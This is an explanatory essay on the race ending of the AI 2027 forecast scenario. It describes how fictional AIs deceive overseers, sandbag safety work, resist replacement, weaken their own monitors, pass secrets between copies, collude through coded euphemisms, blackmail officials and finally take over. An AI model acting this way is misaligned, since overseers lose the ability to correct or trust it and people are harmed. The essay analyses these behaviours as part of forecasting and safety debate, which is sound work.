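# How misaligned AI gains power through governments in the AI 2027 scenario

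## What AI 2027 is and where its race ending begins

AI 2027 is a detailed fictional forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 into the 2030s. Five authors published it online on 3 April 2025. The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds increasingly capable AIs while DeepCent, an invented Chinese rival, trails it by a few months. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the "slowdown ending", OpenBrain stops using an AI that its own researchers distrust, and people remain in control. In the "race ending", the company keeps using it, and by the middle of 2030 AIs have killed nearly all of humanity.

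The AIs kill humans late in the race ending. For more than two years before that, they gain power by ordinary political means. American officials come to depend on their advice, and the American and Chinese systems settle their differences on terms that are bad for humans. AI 2027 describes such a government as captured, meaning that its officials keep their posts but decide as the AI wants.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who left in 2024 over the company's approach to safety. He runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts AI development. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard computer science student at the time. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a readable story. Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario, in August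 2021. He got many things wrong in it but predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first, and it seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They recommend neither as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

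A story built this way can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. Lifland accepts this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but he sees value in working through a specific case even if it is improbable. The authors are also less confident about the later parts of the story. Up to 2026 they mostly extend existing trends. By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

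### The year in the title

In a note added to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. They never forecast that all this would probably happen by 2027. A median can fall well after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland, for instance, put his median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders at 2030. The scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

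Their forecasts have since shifted later, then earlier again. A revision in July 2025 moved their forecasting model's median a year and a half later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

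The newest forecast, dated 10 November 2026, is a much larger jump. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

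Others who take the METR estimate seriously draw weaker conclusions from it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that faster AI research is not evidence that the resulting systems will soon surpass people at everything else. The exact year matters less to the political story than the speed. OpenBrain's officials and executives have weeks to make decisions that would ordinarily take years, with a rival close behind.

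### How Agent-4 comes to want the wrong things

OpenBrain numbers its AIs. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is the first to do AI research better than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Nobody at OpenBrain intends this, and AI 2027 begins its explanation with how such systems come about.

Engineers train a large neural network on examples and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing an AI's behaviour line by line. OpenBrain trains each of its AIs to follow the Spec, a document that states the goals and rules they should have. The company cannot look inside an AI to check whether the training worked, so it can only watch how the AI behaves.

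Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at long, difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but the overseers can judge honesty only in narrow areas where they can check the answer. Elsewhere, a merely convincing statement scores as well as a true one. The training therefore favours whatever mix of habits and aims gets the best results, and that mix does not match the Spec.

The AI Futures Project describes two ways training can cause this drift. Training can stretch an AI's concepts, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. It can also turn means into ends. An AI learns early that gathering information, accumulating resources and impressing people help with nearly every task. At first it does these things to be a better assistant. But reasoning back to that purpose each time takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually removes the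 reasoning, and the AI comes to pursue these things for their own sake.

The models become misaligned gradually. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 is honest only where its trainers can verify what it says, but it is not plotting anything. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. It roughly wants to continue AI research, keep growing in knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. It bears humans no malice but gives their preferences almost no weight. The desire to avoid shutdown belongs to the collective of about 300,000 copies. A single copy does not mind being switched off, because that happens constantly in the course of the work.

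AI 2027 says there is no consensus about what goals AI systems like Agent-4 would develop, and it offers its account as one specific hypothesis. It does point to early signs of misalignment. For example, OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating its grading system in training, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. They could read that model's reasoning, but Agent-4 passes long strings of numbers, rather than words, from one step of its reasoning to the next, and neither humans nor Agent-3 can follow them. Much of the race ending depends on this guess about how AIs will reason. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be considerably more hopeful.

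Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain rather than trying to escape, because it has more to gain there. As long as it looks aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it responsibilities, and the most valuable of these is designing the next system, Agent-5. An escape would put that at risk. So Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed, holding back only on the small share of safety research that might expose it and on any work that might lead OpenBrain to replace it. It plans to build an Agent-5 that serves Agent-4 while appearing to follow the Spec. Agent-5 will later take the same patient approach with the government.

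### How the government comes in

Officials first see these systems as weapons. In February 2027 OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is practically the only body that could still stop it. The officials take most interest in Agent-2's ability to hack, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Somebody suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry talk the President out of it.

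Then Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team, and in May everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance. These measures give the government more control over who can access the AIs, but little information about the AIs themselves. In the process, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers, which leaves fewer of the people most likely to object. By July the President supports the company so firmly that its competitors' calls for regulation fail.

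In August the President begins to doubt the AIs. They now clearly dominate AI research, and defence officials are asking whether a lead of a few months could undermine nuclear deterrence. The President is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. He asks whether they are entirely on his side and whether it is safe to connect them to military command systems. OpenBrain, which has the most to lose from a bad answer, tells him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. Its tests cannot establish that. When the safety team examined Agent-3 in the spring, the results were equally consistent with an AI that had absorbed the Spec and one that was biding its time.

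The White House meanwhile prepares in case it loses its lead. One plan would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. The Pentagon draws up another plan for military strikes on data centres in China. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI "goes rogue", which its members think is unlikely. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that an AI might escape and find a foreign protector. Nobody knows what a good plan would look like, but the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system to shut down any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity.

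That precaution is much better suited to an AI that breaks out than to one that intends to stay and be useful, because someone has to recognise the suspicious activity and then be willing to pull the switch. A month later, OpenBrain's researchers find something suspicious, which leads to a series of meetings.

### The memo and the vote

The evidence against Agent-4 comes from two kinds of test. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly and the noise disrupted that. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known for false alarms, but together the findings worry the safety researchers enough to circulate an internal memo. They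 want OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and use it to build a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. Company leaders are interested but hesitate. By this time Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain day to day, including its cybersecurity.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public, learning for the first time that Agent-4 exists, is furious. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. White House officials fear that the AI is misaligned and that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and they also worry about jobs. The administration considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Instead, it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that will decide how the company uses its AIs. The committee consists of government representatives and company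 leaders, including executives whose project is in question. The administration then announces that OpenBrain had been out of control but is now under proper oversight.

The committee's first major decision is whether to stop using Agent-4. The concerned researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety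 training and closer monitoring while work continues at nearly full speed.

Lifland (2026) has since argued, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, for something close to the course these executives dismiss: a pause in real-world AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a determined attempt to agree on a slowdown with China.

The committee members have more than the arguments to consider. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario calls the evidence "speculative but frightening" and adds that the OpenBrain and senior Defense Department officials who decide stand to lose a great deal of power if they slow down. A mistaken decision to stop would also be easier to see than a mistaken decision to continue. If the committee stops and the researchers are wrong, its members will have given up a lead over China for nothing, and everyone will know whose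 decision it was. If it continues and the researchers are right, the harm will come later, from an AI that is doing its best to hide it. The researchers who raised the alarm have much less bargaining power, and once they lose the argument, they can only hope that the problem was never real.

In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The rivalry with China, the ambiguous evidence and the members' own interests are enough to explain the vote, even if Agent-4 persuaded no one.

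OpenBrain then edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 carries on more cautiously and turns to its main assignment, designing Agent-5, which it builds around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

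## How Agent-5 wins the trust of American officials

Training left Agent-4 with a jumble of drives, and it does not know which are real goals and which are only urges or means to something else. When it designs its successor, Agent-5, it puts that question off and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. This means gathering power and resources and removing threats, so that the Agent-4 collective can later grow in whatever way it decides. The AI Futures Project points out in a footnote that the two AIs therefore have different goals.

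The Spec has no influence on Agent-5. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to an adult who has lost the faith he grew up in, and Agent-5 to that adult's child, who never had it.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, running 400,000 copies that share a memory. In AI research, a single copy is twice as far beyond the best human genius as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. Agent-5 has had no special training in politics, but it learns quickly and can study the company's email and internal messages. It has already worked out how to make the next AI loyal to itself, and now seeks more freedom to act and more control over events.

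### Reassuring the committee

Agent-5 starts with the Oversight Committee, which voted 6–4 in October to keep using Agent-4 and could still stop Agent-5. It hides any evidence that would alarm the members and quickly supplies polished evidence that reassures them they decided correctly. They no longer have an independent test of the system, because the case for its safety now comes from the system itself. The flaws in that case are too subtle for reviewers to find, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

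OpenBrain's technical monitoring fails partly because of cost. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are all supposed to watch Agent-5, but Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent AI. Most of the monitoring therefore falls to Agent-2, which is far too weak to monitor Agent-5 effectively. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. People can read all the real code, since someone might notice if Agent-5 faked it, but they cannot understand it.

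AI 2027 portrays the committee as easy to persuade. Its members decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. By the scenario's dates, though, the vote was only a month earlier. A few weeks without a disaster is weak evidence, and the members' confidence looks more like reluctance to reopen a decision.

Agent-5 then shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy. Its copies produce prototypes and visualisations of highly profitable products, better-run power plants and better-run data centres. Other visualisations show how, with the military's cooperation, it could launch untraceable cyberattacks on China and decisively win the arms race. Agent-5 also offers to lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf. The committee is jubilant and grants it autonomy in all these areas, so the company itself sends Agent-5 into politics.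 Agent-5 does not have to change the members' aims, since they already wanted everything it offered. They leave the monitoring system in place and feel they are still supervising Agent-5, though they no longer approve each step of its work.

### China offers a pause

DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's General Secretary is desperate for both sides to slow down. He understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. When OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop while it is winning, he nods and lets the race continue.

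Agent-5 influences the President's decision not to pause only through the lead it provides. The President keeps the prospect of victory but gives up the only check that could have worked without proof that Agent-5 was dangerous. A pause would have given the safety researchers more time, whatever the committee believed.

The President also makes this decision on the advice of the people with the most to lose from a pause. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Kokotajlo explained to the podcaster Patel how this comes about. OpenBrain's executives know far more than the President, and Congress and the courts are largely out of the loop. The company could try to keep him uninformed too, but he might crack down hard if a whistleblower told him. So in early 2027 the company gave him demonstrations meant to alarm him, then used his attention to lobby for less red tape and perhaps for measures that slow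 its competitors. By November he is used to hearing about AI from OpenBrain.

A president could refuse this offer even if Agent-5 were perfectly obedient. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI's future that academics have been developing since 2019, and reports that the game's results support the worry that runaway competition leads to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The players are people using cards and dice, so no AI is manipulating them. But they are not responsible for a real country, so their choices are limited evidence of what a president would do.

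### An adviser officials cannot give up

In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video as a charismatic avatar, works like the best employee they have ever had but 100 times faster, and is better company than any human. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. For classified work, the government uses separate groups of copies on secure machines, specially trained to keep secrets. Agent-5 has built in ways around that training, so a copy that learns something important can pass it to the rest. Governments normally limit the damage one disloyal adviser can do by restricting what each adviser knows, but this no longer works when the copies can share what they learn.

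Within a few months, Agent-5 has information about everything important in OpenBrain and the federal government, and most senior officials trust its advice. The AI Futures Project compares losing it to losing a laptop and a best friend at once. The officials still have the authority to shut it down, but doing so would now be a serious personal loss for each of them.

Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. Colleagues call those who object on principle luddites and the others dinosaurs, while Agent-5 is always gracious about them. Then rivals who do use it outperform them. AI 2027 puts this in a footnote, but it is one of the more important steps in the scenario because it explains how independent-minded officials lose influence without anyone plotting against them. An official who distrusts Agent-5 can either use it anyway or lose influence to someone who does. OpenBrain reasoned in much the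 same way about its rival DeepCent.

Rival politicians also end up with the same adviser, and by the 2027 holidays American politics has become friendlier and less partisan. In the interview with Patel, Alexander observed that a president can dismiss an economist such as Larry Summers because he distrusts the man's politics. He suggested, as a hopeful possibility, that some political disputes might become easier to settle if everyone consulted one superintelligent AI that was never wrong. In the race ending, sharing one adviser removes a safeguard, since bad advice often comes to light when somebody else's adviser attacks it.

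Agent-5 carefully uses its position to slant its advice and trade favours. It might tell one official that a certain senator is interested in some measure, and suggest that helping her could win her support for their agenda. The official gets a useful deal, and Agent-5 becomes the go-between for people who are supposed to check one another, knowing what each of them wants. It mostly follows the rules, but may occasionally blackmail an especially stubborn official, only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

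A few critics warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but they have only circumstantial evidence, such as that it seems to play down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. Other people remember earlier warnings that AI would bring bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes. None of that happened, so they dismiss the new warnings too. A wrong forecast about bioweapons is weak evidence about whether an adviser is slanting its advice, but the public treats both warnings as alarmism. As long as Agent-5 avoids a visible disaster, people will keep dismissing its critics.

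By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. The economy is booming, and copies of Agent-5 in government manage the transition so well that people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors such as terrorists. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that this safety case is true. Agent-5's refusal to help bad actors makes people more willing to trust it on matters they cannot check.

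The remaining sceptics object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, which are not proofs and rest on doubtful assumptions. Others answer that the cases are convincing and that nothing bad has happened. Some sceptics admit they were wrong, and even suspicious people often soften after long conversations with Agent-5. By then it is probably too late. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

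### Why Agent-5 does not attempt a coup

According to AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027, when there is enough disruption for it to manufacture a pretext. But humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and could probably shut Agent-5 down if a coup gave them reason to try. Working through existing institutions gives them no such reason, and Agent-5's position improves with every month that officials rely on it.

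Agent-5 can wait because it expects eventually to use resources far beyond Earth, and starting a few years later would reduce the space it could ever reach by only a tiny fraction. If it attempted a coup and failed, it might lose everything. It should therefore accept a long delay for even a small improvement in its chances, and according to AI 2027, it cares much more about reliability than speed.

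This reasoning would fail if Agent-5 expected OpenBrain to expose or replace it soon, or DeepCent to overtake it, because waiting would then be riskier than moving quickly. In the scenario, the monitors are failing, the committee is content and the President has just rejected a pause, so Agent-5 has little reason to hurry.

Kastner, who wrote a related scenario in which Agent-5 helps the company's chief executive rise to power, reached a similar view for a different reason. An earlier draft included a military coup, but Kastner dropped it after deciding that a superintelligence able to control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably find a less heavy-handed way. Kastner's argument is about ability, whereas the AI Futures Project's is about risk. Kastner's applies best to an AI that already has robots, and Agent-5 does not have an army of them in December 2027.

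### Persuasion without mind control

AI 2027 depicts Agent-5 winning officials' trust through ordinary corporate politics and lobbying. The scenario deliberately leaves out superpersuasion, the supposed ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything. In a note on the subject, the AI Futures Project says that a superintelligence might be able to type some text that makes a person betray their country, but that it is not sure this would work on a typical individual.

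Agent-5 has advantages over other lobbyists. Its advice is better and faster than anyone else's, and it reacts sooner to new developments. Many important people already believe it is trustworthy, so it only has to keep giving them arguments for something they want to be true. They also have less time to consider whether to trust it because they are busy with voters, jobs, the opposition party and China.

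Alexander is somewhat bolder about persuasion in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He reports that the team argued over whether to include superpersuasion and ended up "weakly predicting" that it is possible. He regards charisma as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others, and sees no reason an AI could not learn it even faster. He also doubts that the most charismatic humans are near any natural limit. If they were, many people would be bunched at the top, as runners would be if physics capped human speed at 15 miles an hour. Instead there are rare outliers such as Bill Clinton, which suggests that the human maximum depends on population size. This is a fair argument that an AI could be more charming than Clinton, but it does not show how much the extra charm would sway someone with good reasons to refuse, a doubt that critics have raised. Alexander himself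 says the plot changes little if superpersuasion is impossible.

The note also cites the AI-box experiment, a game that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised to challenge people who were sure no AI could talk its way out of confinement. One player acts as the AI and the other as a gatekeeper, who can win by refusing to release it. They type to each other for at least two hours, and afterwards neither may reveal what was said. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, promising the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if he failed, and both let him out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* lists three later games. He won the first and lost the next two. Another player, Tuxedage, reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

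These games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal". They involve a handful of volunteers, and secrecy prevents anyone from studying what worked. The rules also require the gatekeeper to decide alone, without consulting friends or making the AI persuade a committee, whereas American officials have colleagues, staff and a committee.

The game is closer to the scenario in two other respects. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the imaginary AI, the person playing the AI decides what the test shows, much as Agent-5 controls what the committee learns about it. Tuxedage also advises people never to play against a friend, partly because a friend knows them better, can tailor arguments to them and gets more of their sympathy. By 2028 Agent-5 knows its officials very well, and many of them would miss it as they would miss a friend.

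### Would a typical lobbyist be enough?

AI 2027 says in its note on superpersuasion that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 would still have its research ability, its speed, its hundreds of thousands of copies and its influence over the systems meant to monitor it, none of which a human lobbyist has.

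Much of the story still holds on those terms. The President rejects the pause without any help from Agent-5. The committee grants Agent-5 autonomy because it offers results they already want, and officials use it because it is useful and their rivals have it. Critics lose credibility because earlier warnings did not come true. None of these steps requires Agent-5 to be misaligned, either, and officials would come to depend on an aligned AI in much the same way. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain successfully aligns a line of AIs that includes Safer-3. The company's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics.

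However, officials might come to depend on Agent-5 more slowly if it understood strategy only as well as a typical lobbyist does, because part of its appeal is that it finds better strategies than officials can. They would still have a tireless assistant that could explain anything and produce a report in moments. They would probably find it hard to give up, though perhaps not everyone who refused to use it would ruin their career.

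Slanting advice takes no special talent, and lobbyists do it routinely. But officials discount what lobbyists tell them because they know whom the lobbyists work for, and they usually hear the opposite case from another lobbyist. Officials think Agent-5 works for them, so even mediocre persuasion could strongly influence their decisions, provided they never find out whose interests it serves.

Agent-5 needs much more than a lobbyist's skill to keep officials from discovering its true loyalties. It has to give the committee a false case for its safety that survives expert review, undermine its own monitors and pass secrets between secure systems unnoticed. These tasks require research and hacking, and the authors' claim does not affect Agent-5's superhuman ability at both. They are right that the plot does not need superhuman charm, but it does need superhuman deception. Kastner, who originally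 imagined Agent-5 as superhuman at politics, tentatively considers a weaker version that combines the skill of the best human politicians with extremely good information about what everyone wants and knows, but even that version would have to hide its loyalties.

Patel told Kokotajlo and Alexander that he doubts Agent-5 could keep up the deception, because lies are hard to keep consistent. With so many copies at work, he argued, one that was cut off from the others would eventually have to invent a story and get caught. Kokotajlo replied that Agent-4 gets caught in roughly this way, and OpenBrain carries on anyway. He expects people to react similarly to later slips. Alexander added that people already explain away each new failure, including lies and threats, as a quirk of training.

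If they are right, Agent-5 can survive some mistakes, as long as none of them proves that it is misaligned. But inconclusive evidence can lead to proof if somebody investigates it. In the slowdown ending, researchers isolate several earlier versions of Agent-4, ask each the same questions about its research and catch them telling contradictory lies, which convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-5 would be harder to catch, and by December 2027 the officials who could order such an interrogation are talking to it for hours a day.

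## How the American and Chinese AIs make a deal against the humans

By early 2028 most senior American officials rely on Agent-5, and DeepCent-2, the newest system from OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is the only outsider that understands what Agent-5 is doing. DeepCent-2 is slightly superhuman and also misaligned, and it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. It may have no better evidence than Agent-5's human critics, but it knows from its own case that an AI can behave perfectly while it waits for power.

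The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. The race ending does not describe how they make contact. In the slowdown ending, where DeepCent-2 makes a similar approach, the AI Futures Project suggests that it could hide its message in euphemisms in its public writing. The other AI would understand the euphemisms, but they would not prove anything to a human.

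The AIs have reason to cooperate because both could lose everything in a fight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in an open conflict Agent-5 would win 60% of the time and DeepCent-2 30%, and that in the other 10% humans would notice and shut both down. If each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, Agent-5 should prefer any guaranteed share above 60% to fighting, and DeepCent-2 any share above 30%. A deal removes the humans' 10% chance of winning, so the AIs can divide that 10% between them in any proportion and both do better than they would by fighting.

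The deal is difficult because each AI would do even better by cooperating only until it is strong enough to take everything. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario with several leading American companies, argues that misaligned AIs can cooperate without trust as long as none can win alone. Once one might be able to, they need a way to enforce the deal. In AI 2027, they get one in 2029. Until then, each AI benefits from having the other as an enemy.

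### An enemy for each government

Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, including new drones and hypersonic missiles, and to plan a nuclear first strike. It promises to supply, within a few months, weapons that can resist whatever China produces. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. AI 2027 never states that the two AIs planned this together, but the scare comes right after their agreement. Each warning also makes the other come true, so an analyst who doubted the first briefing would soon find evidence for it. Once American factories start building weapons in response to the Chinese threat, China does face a threat from America.

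The AI Futures Project suggests that Agent-5 might, for example, offer undersea drones that could follow China's nuclear submarines and destroy them all at once, leaving China unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Agent-5 could also take over much of the analysis that occupies close to a million people in American intelligence, so an analyst who doubts Agent-5 would be reading its summaries. In every war game, it proves to be the best strategist the country has. The generals are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop, but they speed up its deployment anyway.

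Both countries then create special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary regulations and an AI plans production. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high salaries, and Agent-5 directs their work in detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, about as many as American factories now build cars in a month.

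AI 2027 estimates that this robot economy could double in about a year without outside help, and faster while it can trade with the human economy, which takes about 20 years to double. It points out that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars annually and probably weighs well under a million tons. But the plant depends on parts and materials from elsewhere, so the comparison covers only the last stage of production. AI 2027 also cites the conversion of factories during the Second World War, and guesses that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast. A slower build-up would delay the rest of the story but not necessarily change it, since Agent-5 is willing to wait.

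In December 2027, Agent-5 avoids an open coup partly because humans still have more physical power. A year later, both governments are paying to end that advantage, each thinking it is defending itself.

### What the governments sign in 2029

By 2029 both sides have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices the drones, and bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones. The rest of the world is horrified. After much debate, in which AIs help both sides, the two governments agree to stop the build-up. The main term, proposed by the AIs, is that both countries will replace them with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its chips together. America ceremonially replaces all the chips that run Agent-5, and China does the same with its own system, both under international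 monitoring.

The governments think they have replaced two dangerous rival AIs with a neutral guardian, Consensus-1, but the treaty is a compromise between the AIs. Consensus-1 serves Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart. Agent-5 was built to serve Agent-4, so the AI that OpenBrain's researchers wanted to shelve in 2027 gets a share of control over the future. Replacing both AIs also leaves no rival AI that might gain by exposing Consensus-1.

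Consensus-1 waits to turn on people because it is more certain to succeed once it has more power. By late 2029 the special economic zones are overcrowded, and governments allow new ones around the world. Most people live on a generous basic income, while leaders and managers pretend to do their jobs. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower them, but each week without an attack makes people more confident that there will never be one.

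In early 2030 the robot economy runs out of room. Its pollution would once have provoked resistance, but the AIs have captured government and the media, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone before killing them, and drones kill the few survivors. Officials had approved the weapons, the zones, the treaty and the expansion. The AIs needed soldiers, workers and officials on their side while they were rivals, or appeared to be, but Consensus-1 does not need any humans.

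### A treaty that needs no trust

The AI Futures Project describes replacing both AIs as one way for two powers to keep a bargain even if each expects the other to cheat. The two powers first design a new AI to carry out their compromise. This is impossible today, but the group thinks it will be easy once somebody knows how to align a superintelligence, because the method that aligns an AI to a company's Spec could also align one to a treaty. Both sides then gradually replace their old systems, each checking that the other keeps pace.

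If one side breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's. If each side began with 100 units of computing power, the side that cheats would have 70 units against 130. Halfway through, it would have 50 against 150, so cheating becomes less attractive as the replacement proceeds. Either side can still hide a few data centres, but once most of a country's chips run the new AI, it will use those chips to look for the hidden sites.

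The numbers are less reassuring if one side is much stronger. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If America broke the treaty after 30% of its chips had been replaced, it would have 350 units against 250, and it would keep an advantage until 40% had been replaced. Computing power is only a rough measure of strength, and the AI Futures Project suggests replacing the most important chips first as a partial solution. Even so, the weaker side takes the greater risk at the beginning.

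### Could the AIs rely on it?

The mechanism works only if Consensus-1 has the goals its designers agreed on. Agent-4 has already built one successor that serves its interests, so in the story the technique exists. However, Agent-5 is far beyond the top human geniuses in every field by mid-2028, while DeepCent-2 was only slightly superhuman a few months earlier. If the gap remains, DeepCent-2 will have to check a design that a much cleverer partner helped to write and has good reason to rig. OpenBrain's researchers were in the same position with Agent-5, and it fooled them. AI 2027 does not explain why designing Consensus-1 jointly would protect DeepCent-2 any better. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the AIs that build a version of Consensus-1 are "not entirely confident" that they have given it the right goals.

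The AIs and the governments also need to verify different things. Inspectors can check that a data centre uses the new chips, which run only Consensus-1. This check is much more useful to the AIs, which helped choose Consensus-1's goals, than to the governments, which depend on the AIs to tell them what those goals are.

A treaty to stop using the chips would avoid this problem. The AI Futures Project calls this the most reliable option because inspectors would only have to check that the chips are off. It would be extremely costly, and each side would suspect the other of hiding chips, but nobody would have to trust one AI's account of another. The group now wants governments to slow down well before AIs are negotiating for them. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

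The bargain would also fail if either AI preferred to expose the other. Agent-5 could tell Beijing that DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and if Chinese leaders believed this, they might shut DeepCent-2 down, removing America's main rival. DeepCent-2 could expose Agent-5 in the same way, so both have a reason to keep quiet. They may also doubt that anyone would listen.

In the slowdown ending, the Americans' aligned AI, Safer-4, strongly suspects that China's DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. In June 2028, American diplomats offer to prove it if China lets them examine the system. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests that China can run in its own data centres, but the tests find no problem. The diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no further progress. AI 2027 is making an argument through a story that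 was written with a bargain already in mind, but the difficulty seems real, because a government has good reason to doubt an enemy who tells it to switch off its best AI.

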